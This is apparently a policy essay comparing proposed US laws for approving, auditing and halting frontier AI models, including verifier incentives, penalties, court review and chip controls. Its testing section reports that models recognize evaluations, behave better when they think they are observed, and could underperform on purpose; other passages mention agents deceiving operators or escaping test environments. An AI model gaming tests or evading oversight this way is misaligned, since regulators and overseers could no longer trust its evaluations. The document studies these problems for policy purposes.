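S. 5616 falls in between. The developer would have to supply the evidence, but the under secretary could prohibit release only after finding the safeguards inadequate, and could allow it even then. A reviewer who couldn't tell whether the safeguards were adequate would have trouble making that finding honestly, so a model with uncertain safeguards would probably reach the market.

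The Senate negotiators considered another approach in September 2026. Rozen reported that their draft would create a "duty of care" requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The Commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

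Under this standard, a developer would only have to prove that it took precautions. A company can show that it guarded its model's weights, hired testers and fixed what they found, which is much easier than showing that nothing will go wrong. But a careful developer can still end up with a dangerous model. It was also unclear what the senators would count as "reasonable".

The burden of proof also affects how much evidence exists. If only proof of danger can stop a model, its developer has some reason not to look very hard for it. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft try to correct for this with outside assessments, so how well they work depends a good deal on who the assessors are.

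### Which part of the government should decide?

Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 framework would have given the decision to a new independent body. Such a body could hire people specifically for this job and would have no other mission. But it would start with no laboratories and no experience of turning down a powerful company.

S. 5616 and the FRONTIER Act would each create an under secretary in the Commerce Department, which already has CAISI's testers. The president would appoint this official with the Senate's consent under S. 5616, while the Commerce secretary would do so under the FRONTIER Act. S. 5616 would also require eight named agencies to lend the office at least one employee each for a year or more. They include the NSA and the National Nuclear Security Administration, so the office would have some weapons expertise from the start.

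A possible objection to Commerce is that its job includes promoting American business. It also forced Anthropic's models off the market in June, so people could reasonably worry that it would be too lenient with some companies and too harsh with others.

S. 2938 relies on the Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories and is used to secret work. Its testers would have to match the skill of sophisticated attackers and, where feasible, arrange outside assessments. The department's experience should help with weapons risks but has no obvious bearing on civil liberties. Gottheimer and Lawler chose the NSA, whose strengths are similarly narrow.

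Under Maria Cantwell's principles, published in October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would set safety standards, and the government and outside groups would split the work of testing models continuously. For example, a committee aide said in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) that testing whether a model could help design a biological or nuclear weapon might need national security expertise, while an outside group might know more about agents that deceive their operators or escape from a test environment.

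That seems sensible, because much knowledge of weapons design is secret, and a lot of the research on deceptive models happens outside government. But someone would still have to decide what to do if a model did well on one set of tests and badly on another.

The choice of tester also divided the Senate negotiators in September, Stan reported. Klobuchar wanted government experts involved, and one idea under discussion was to let the Commerce secretary send in government auditors to test products. By early October, Ted Cruz was saying he wanted a role for "independent judges" in AI safety, by which he may have meant either outside evaluators or courts.

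The talks stalled without settling this, and Democrats may not agree among themselves either. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, listed "robust third-party evaluation requirements" among his priorities in November, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

The choice of tester matters because testers decide what to ask a model, which tools to give it and when to stop trying. A tester who gives up after a day may honestly report that a model can't do something that a more patient tester would have got it to do.

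### Can a verifier judge the company that pays it?

Under the FRONTIER Act, each very large developer would have to hire an independent verification organization, a government-licensed private body, to continually assess its safeguards. In Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and carry out periodic evaluations, and developers could pay them.

One objection is that an evaluator who upsets a client may lose the next contract. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies took fees from the issuers of the mortgage bonds they rated, and gave top grades to many bonds that didn't deserve them. The pressure could be worse in AI, because there would be so few clients that losing one could cost an evaluator much of its income.

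Anthropic's draft would forbid payments tied to the outcome of an evaluation. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but an evaluator could still hope that one would get its contract renewed. The FRONTIER Act has stronger safeguards. The under secretary would license and oversee the verifiers, who could see a developer's unredacted records at any time and could not misrepresent anything important in their reports. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry.

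A yearly report might not reveal that verifiers had become too friendly with their clients until after it had happened. The government would probably do better to assign the verifiers and pay them from a fee on all large developers, so that no company could shop around for a lenient one.

Drug companies pay for their own trials, as supporters of private verification can reply, but the FDA reviews the data and makes the decision itself. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce secretary would also make the final decision, but would depend partly on verifiers to report dangers. A compromised verifier could therefore do the most damage by staying silent, because the secretary might not learn that a decision was needed.

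### Could the tests support a decision?

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the conditions for approval regulation exist in AI yet. In their account, drug approval works largely because regulators know what the product is and where to look for harm. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, so researchers have learned to measure liver damage and estimate how likely it is. They can do this because thousands of patients take the same molecule, so researchers can pool the results.

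Developers and customers keep altering AI models, so test results for one version can be a poor guide to another. A regulator that receives an incident report may also not know which other models it applies to.

Carpenter and Ezell consider uncertainty about the harms a more serious problem. They cite the economist Frank Knight, who described situations in which people can list the possible events but can't put probabilities on them. With AI even the list is incomplete, because some possible harms have never happened and perhaps nobody has imagined them. Testers tend to study scenarios they have already thought of. Financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis had the same weakness and did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

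Carpenter and Ezell think a regulator would have to consider how people would respond to a danger, as well as the danger itself. They don't conclude that a regulator should assume the worst. Someone can always imagine a model ending the world, and a rule based on that would block every model.

They also point out that the risks can cross borders, and that a developer in a country with weaker rules can build a similar model. They therefore consider international agreement on rules far more important for AI than for medicine.

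Even a capable regulator might have incomplete information. Carpenter and Ezell describe cases where the regulator sees a developer's models but not all of its tests, where it sees every test but the tests missed the warning signs, and where somebody modifies a model after the regulator has approved it. The regulator might not know about some developers at all.

The FDA has similar trouble despite its long experience. A study of drugs approved in 2008 found that five years later, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they owed. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. An AI regulator wouldn't need nearly as many, since there are thousands of banks and only a few frontier developers, but it would start out knowing much less about the companies it supervised.

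### What if a model recognizes the test?

Testing can show that a model is able to complete a dangerous task, but it is much harder to show that a model is unable to, because one that fails might still succeed with better instructions or tools. A developer required to prove its model safe would therefore have difficulty doing so through testing.

Carpenter and Ezell warned in 2024 that training might lead advanced models to behave well in tests but differently in actual use. In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside researchers reported that frontier models sometimes recognized when they were being tested. Some wrote in their step-by-step reasoning that a scenario looked artificial, and in some experiments models behaved better when they classified the scenario as a test. Drug regulators have not faced this problem, because a drug works the same way inside and outside a trial.

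Models that can recognize tests are a bigger problem for some tests than for others. When testers check whether a model can help design a pathogen, a model that recognizes the test can mislead them only by doing badly on purpose. Testers can make that harder, for example by fine-tuning the model on similar tasks. But a test of whether a model would obey its operators when unobserved is worth very little if the model can tell it is being observed. A regulator could therefore be more confident in its results for the weapons risks in S. 5616 than for the scheming in S. 2938, even though many supporters of approval fear loss of control most.

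The FRONTIER Act treats deception during tests rather leniently. Deceiving a developer to get around its controls would count as a "critical safety incident" only if it happened outside a planned evaluation and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. This spares developers from filing a report every time a test does its job. But deception in a test may be the only warning anyone gets. (Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from their models more generally, which might cover some of these cases.)

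Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits for all frontier developers, told the Associated Press in December 2026 that more powerful models are harder to oversee, and that it is "getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing." This difficulty weakens the case for treating a clean audit as proof of safety. It doesn't make audits pointless, since a developer testing its own models has the same difficulty and more reason to overlook it.

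### What could still work

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and it depended on advances in pharmacology, statistics and clinical trials that lawmakers couldn't have mandated. They suggest that regulators could use lighter rules, such as reporting requirements, to learn how to define a model, which tests are informative and how to check on developers. Methods for studying a model's internal workings might also supplement tests of its behavior.

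S. 2938 follows this approach, but on a very short schedule. After the bill became law, the Energy Department would have 90 days to set up its program and 360 days to give Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing. That leaves about nine months for testing before the first plan is due. However, the program would run for seven years, and the department would update the plan at least once a year, so it could correct early mistakes.

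Drug regulators also sometimes decide on incomplete evidence. The most important question about a cancer drug is whether it helps patients live longer, but answering it can take years, so regulators often accept a measurement such as tumor growth as a substitute. An AI regulator might similarly use a model's success at individual laboratory or hacking tasks to estimate the risk of an attack. Cancer researchers can check whether patients whose tumors shrink really do live longer, but nobody has a comparable record of AI-assisted mass-casualty attacks, so an AI regulator would have to rely mainly on expert judgment to link those tasks to the risk.

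Some features of the AI industry would make a regulator's work easier. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data center operators may notice it even if the developer doesn't report it, and a few large companies are easier to supervise than many small ones. Carpenter and Ezell also found some reassurance in the history of drug regulation. Europe long had looser rules than the United States, but it tightened them rather than pulling American standards down.

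They concede that learning from experience has a serious limit, because there may be no good way to recover if the first major accident is bad enough. The gravest risks may therefore call for strict rules before regulators have had time to learn. Tests also provide the least evidence about these risks.

One compromise would require approval only for dangers that testers have some idea how to measure, such as help with biological weapons, and use audits and emergency powers for the rest. Romney and his colleagues proposed roughly this kind of license in 2024. But this approach would do little about loss of control, which is the main reason ControlAI wants licenses.

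## How would the rules be enforced?

Most of the American proposals rely on developers to report their own models, and would therefore work better against a well-known company than against someone who trained a model in secret. The daily fines would be small for a leading developer, so prison terms and court orders would probably deter it more. Nobody could recall an open-weight model once people had copies. A worldwide ban on certain models would need other governments to cooperate.

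### Would anyone notice a secret model?

S. 5616, the U.S. Senate bill of 2024, would require the owners of very large data centers to report them to the Commerce Department. The report would give only the center's location and the owner's name, so officials would not learn from it who was using the computers or for what.

The bill would also make companies that sell advanced chips or rent out computing power check their foreign customers. They would have to record each customer's name, owners and internet address, and where the customer planned to use the product, and report any who might threaten national security. The checks wouldn't cover American customers, so an American startup could rent an American data center without the regulator hearing about it.

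A developer could also use a center below the bill's reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second. A center half that size would take about 23 days to perform 10^26 operations at full speed, or 58 days at a more realistic 40 percent. It would hold about 50,000 chips if each could perform 10^15 operations per second. The local electricity company would notice it, but the owner would not have to report it to the regulator.

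Microsoft's 2023 proposal to license data centers would close much of this gap. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith 2024) illustrates such a system with Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft would need a license for the data centers where OpenAI trained its models, and OpenAI would need one license to train a model there and another to release it. Microsoft could presumably lose its license for hosting an unlicensed training run, so it would have a reason to ask what its customers were doing.

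This check works best when the developer rents its computers. Smith notes that some AI companies own theirs, and those companies would have to refuse their own unlicensed runs.

S. 2938, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would let the Energy Department demand a model's code, training data and weights, but the department would first have to know the model existed. The bill leaves continuous monitoring of chips and cloud computing to the department's later plan for permanent oversight.

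The government may know a developer well and still not know about a model the developer uses only internally. S. 5616 would not require a review of such a model until the developer wanted to give anyone outside the company access. The FRONTIER Act would do better, because its auditors would have access to a large developer's records, staff and systems, and its verifiers' assessments would cover internal use. A company could still hide a model from both, but it would have to break the law and trust everyone who worked on the model to keep quiet.

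The FRONTIER Act would set up a confidential channel for anyone, including employees, to report serious incidents, but it would not protect employees from being fired for doing so. Anthropic's draft would protect whistleblowers, according to Baker Botts.

Salvador's scheme combines audits, whistleblowers and tracking of computing power. This seems the most promising mix, because tracking can show that someone is training a large model but not what the model can do, and an employee who knows may be afraid to say so.

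| Proposal | A known developer's internal model | A secret model from an unknown company |
|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 | No review unless someone outside gets access | Probably missed, unless the company is foreign |
| S. 2938 | Covered, if the developer discloses it | Probably missed |
| FRONTIER Act | Audits and regular risk summaries could reveal it | Probably missed, unless an insider reports it |
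| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators or whistleblowers could reveal it | Probably missed, unless an insider reports it |
| Licensed data centers | Noticed if the developer rents its computers | Noticed if the company rents its computers |
| Salvador | Inspections, audits or whistleblowers could reveal it | Compute tracking could reveal it |

The FRONTIER Act relies heavily on its verifiers but would make them almost impossible to sue. If a verifier missed a danger and people died, the victims' families would need clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. Instead, the under secretary would have to revoke a verifier's license if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Verifiers would therefore have good reason to put every doubt in writing. This might make their reports long and overcautious,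 but verifiers should be less inclined to stay silent to please a client.

### What would a violation cost?

| Violation | Penalty | Fine for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| S. 5616: breaking any requirement | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $90 million |
| S. 5616: knowingly deploying a prohibited model | Up to 10 years in prison, besides the fine above | Up to $90 million |
| S. 2938: refusing to take part, or deploying anyway | At least $1 million a day | At least $90 million |
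| FRONTIER Act: operating without registration | $10,000 a day | $900,000 |
| FRONTIER Act: breaking a reporting or audit rule | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $90 million |
| FRONTIER Act: defying an emergency order | Up to $10 million a day; if willful, also up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million criminal fine | Up to $900 million |

Under S. 2938, the fine for a 90-day violation would be at least $90 million, with no maximum. The FRONTIER Act's fines apply to each violation, so a developer that broke three rules at once could owe three times as much as for breaking one.

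These sums are large for most companies but not for a leading AI developer. In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, or about $178 million a day. A fine of $1 million a day would be about 0.6 percent of daily revenue, and one of $10 million about 5.6 percent. If a forbidden model brought in a tenth of the company's revenue, or about $18 million a day, the company could pay the higher fine and still have about $8 million a day left, before the cost of running the model.

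Fixed fines would hit a smaller developer much harder. A company that barely met the FRONTIER Act's revenue test for a "large" developer would have had revenue of $50 million over three years, or about $46,000 a day. A fine of $1 million a day would be about 22 times its daily revenue. The European Union's AI Act addresses this by capping fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $65 billion in annual revenue, the cap would be almost $2 billion.

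Prison would probably deter executives more than fines, because a company can pay its executives' fines for them. The FRONTIER Act's criminal penalty would apply to anyone who willfully violated an emergency order or willfully directed a violation, so an executive couldn't avoid it by having an engineer release the model. A federal court would also have to issue an injunction against anyone who had violated an emergency order or was about to. Anyone who ignored the injunction would be in contempt of court.

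S. 5616 also has a prison term of up to 10 years, but only for deploying a model that the under secretary has already prohibited. The under secretary can begin a review only after the developer sends notice. If a developer released a model without sending notice, it would face fines and perhaps a lawsuit from the attorney general, but nobody would face prison under the bill. This gives an executive with a dangerous model a reason to release it without notice rather than risk a refusal.

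Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans a bill that would impose criminal penalties on AI company employees who deploy unauthorized systems or disable technical safeguards, according to news reports summarized by Crowell & Moring.

Penalties also require someone willing to impose them. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could sue over reporting and audit violations, which would help if an administration was reluctant to sue a company it liked. But a federal lawsuit over the same violations would pause the state's case, and only the US attorney general could enforce an emergency order.

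The bill is also lenient toward a developer that disagrees with its verifier. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would respond to the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether the response was adequate. The bill sets no clear penalty for an inadequate response, though the secretary could issue an emergency order if danger was imminent.

### Who could order a model to stop?

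An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would take effect as soon as the developer received it. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Commerce secretary would have to show "adequate evidence" but would also make the final decision.

Courts could not review a provisional order until the secretary had replaced it with a final one, unless a developer argued that the law itself was unconstitutional. The government could therefore keep a model off the market for up to 45 days without defending its evidence before a judge. If the provisional order then lapsed, a judge might never examine it. Anthropic's 18-day suspension in June 2026 would have fit within those 45 days.

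A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., but the order would normally stay in force during the case. The judge could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. This standard favors the government, because a judge must uphold a reasonable decision even if he or she would have decided differently.

Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to persuade a judge in the same court before it could stop anything. This is one reason Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces Bullock's posts on the subject.

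Bullock also objects that the draft gives the government almost no authority to write rules. He considers that authority a great strength of the FRONTIER Act. Because the draft doesn't require evaluators to have a license, he expects them to compete for clients by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

He does see a case for the weaker powers. A president who disliked a particular AI company could most easily abuse the powers to write rules and to shut down models, so it might make sense to limit both. He also thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, for example by giving outside auditors better access to information.

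Nathan Calvin, another critic quoted in the same post, is much angrier about the draft. He writes that Commerce would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would not have to defer to its conclusion. The judge would also have to consider how stopping the model would harm the developer, but the draft does not tell the judge to weigh the harm from letting it run. He thinks this could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law.

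Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended going to court but agreed that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used" (quoted in thezvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He compared the process to how courts handle urgent workplace and chemical hazards. He pointed out that the draft would let a judge halt a developer's internal use of a model, and that the government would keep its export controls.

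Mowshowitz replies that a court can order a halt to an urgent workplace hazard before the employer has heard about the case. He wants the same for AI, with the model taken down before the case is argued, because some mistakes could be impossible to undo.

The two sides seem to disagree more about the burden of proof than about who should decide. A judge can issue a temporary order within hours, so requiring a court order need not leave a dangerous model running for long. If Anthropic's draft let a judge suspend a model briefly on preliminary evidence and required a full hearing soon afterward, it would address much of the safety objection and still protect the company from an official acting alone.

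Courts may also be able to stop a model without a new federal law. Mowshowitz reports that eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to forbid further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards are in place. Calvin reads Anthropic's draft as preventing states from enforcing such court orders. Cimino said Anthropic would revise its language on state powers, including by clarifying that states could regulate a developer's ability to shut down its models.

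### Would the courts allow an approval requirement?

A developer could challenge an approval requirement as a "prior restraint", a rule that people must get the government's permission before they speak. American courts are much more suspicious of these rules than of penalties imposed after speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) still expect approval regulation to survive a free-speech challenge if Congress designs it carefully.

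They think that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. In the nearest precedent, Daniel Bernstein challenged arms-export rules that required a license to publish Snuffle, his encryption program. In 1996 a federal district court agreed with him that software could be speech. But the appeals court did not regard object code as speech, because it instructs machines rather than communicating with people. Weights look more like object code, since nobody can learn much from reading billions of numbers. The case set no binding precedent, however, so a future court could decide otherwise.

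Mark and Scher argue that even if weights were protected speech, the government could probably require approval as long as developers got fair procedures. The Supreme Court set out the classic version of these procedures in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required film censors to act quickly, go to court to ban a film, and prove their case there. Courts have since demanded less of permit rules that don't depend on what people say.

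If judges applied the *Freedman* standard in full, Anthropic's draft would probably be the safest of these proposals from legal challenge, because the government would have to go to a judge first. The FRONTIER Act's 45 days without ordinary court review would be easier to challenge. So would a scheme like Salvador's, in which the developer has to wait as long as the regulator takes to respond. A firm deadline for each decision would help.

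Mark and Scher are less confident about a related idea, classifying dangerous AI research as secret. They expect courts to presume that such a ban on publication is unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. An approval regulator could face the same objection if it tried to stop a developer from publishing its training methods as well as its model.

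They see a bigger obstacle in the "major questions" doctrine, which bars an agency from claiming a power of vast economic or political importance unless Congress has clearly granted it. A president therefore probably couldn't build a full approval regime out of older statutes. A new law could largely avoid this problem by stating the power explicitly, as S. 5616 and the FRONTIER Act do.

But a new law would not necessarily make the agency fast. An agency usually has to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before issuing the final version, which companies can then challenge in court. S. 5616 gives the government a year to write its regulations and design its evaluation, and the FRONTIER Act allows 180 days for its main rules. Mark and Scher worry that AI may advance too quickly for this process. Smith thinks speed may be the most important quality a licensing body could have.

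Congress could write the detailed requirements into the law, but it would have to pass another law whenever they went out of date. Anthropic's draft, which Bullock criticizes for its limited rulemaking, has this drawback. The FRONTIER Act avoids some of the delay by allowing emergency orders without new rules. An approval regulator could also write a general standard once and apply it to each model, much as the FDA does with drugs. It would have to repeat the slow process only to change the standard.

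Enforcement could raise privacy objections too. Bullock thinks Anthropic's provision on auditors' access to information has problems under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. S. 2938 might face a similar challenge, because it would let the Energy Department demand a company's weights and training data without specifying how the company could object.

### Models that nobody can recall

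If a developer broke the rules by publishing a model's weights, the government could punish the developer but could not get the model back.

An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted in concert with them. It would probably reach a cloud company that kept running the model for the developer after learning of the order, but probably not a stranger who had downloaded the weights months earlier. The order would normally cover modified versions too, so the developer couldn't make a small change and release the model under a new name, but it would do little about versions that strangers had made.

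The AI Kill Switch Act could be stricter toward open-weight models than its sponsors have suggested. It requires developers to keep the ability to shut down a system, which no developer can do once other people are running copies on their own computers. Read literally, the bill would make it illegal to publish a covered model's weights, although its high revenue test would exempt most open-weight developers.

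### Foreign developers and their chips

The American bills are broad enough to cover a foreign company that offers its model in the United States, but a court can't easily collect a fine from a company with no American assets. Its executives would have little reason to fear prison if they stayed at home. The government would have more influence over the company's American partners. For example, it could stop cloud companies and other businesses from distributing the model, though determined users could still find it.

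The United States can also restrict the chips that foreign developers need. Lau and colleagues describe how difficult this was in 2026. Chinese developers could rent restricted chips in data centers outside China, and Commerce did not address this loophole until it issued a new rule on November 16. Commerce agents also spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, for suspected chip smuggling before the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025. Commerce added the company to its trade blacklist on November 23, 2026.

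S. 5616's customer checks are meant for buyers like these, but a seller learns little from recording what a customer says about its owners and location if the customer is lying. Checking where the chips are would be more reliable, and Nvidia has begun requiring some overseas cloud providers to do this.

The government can also weaken this form of enforcement by allowing companies to sell the chips. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. If each could perform 10^15 operations per second, they would fill more than 17 of the half-size data centers described earlier. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted shipments to China of the H200, the model involved.

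### How much would each proposal depend on other countries?

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft depend least on other countries. Both would apply mainly to large companies that do business in the United States, and most of the leading developers are American. A treaty would help if foreign developers caught up, but the United States could enforce either law without one.

S. 5616 would need more foreign cooperation to achieve its aim of preventing AI-assisted attacks. The bill would not cover a model available only abroad, which a terrorist could use to plan an attack on the United States. The review would still protect Americans as long as American developers were well ahead, because the most dangerous models would pass through it first. Salvador's scheme has the same limitation, though its security rules could make it harder for foreign governments to steal American models.

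Of all the proposals, the bans on superintelligence depend most on other countries. ControlAI, Sanders and Casar fear a system that could harm everyone wherever it was built, so an American ban would not be enough if China or another capable country went ahead. The ban could still delay superintelligence if American companies were leading, and it might make an agreement with China easier to reach. But a government that didn't trust the others to comply might go ahead too.

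In 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed an international authority modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The comparison suits inspections because large data centers, like nuclear plants, are expensive and hard to hide. However, inspectors might not be able to tell whether a data center was training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one. They would need access to the owner's records, which companies and governments would be reluctant to give.

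The nuclear agency is a less encouraging model for punishing violations. When it finds that a country has broken its commitments, it can refer the case to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. An AI authority that worked the same way could not punish either country without its consent, even though nearly all the leading developers are based in those two countries.
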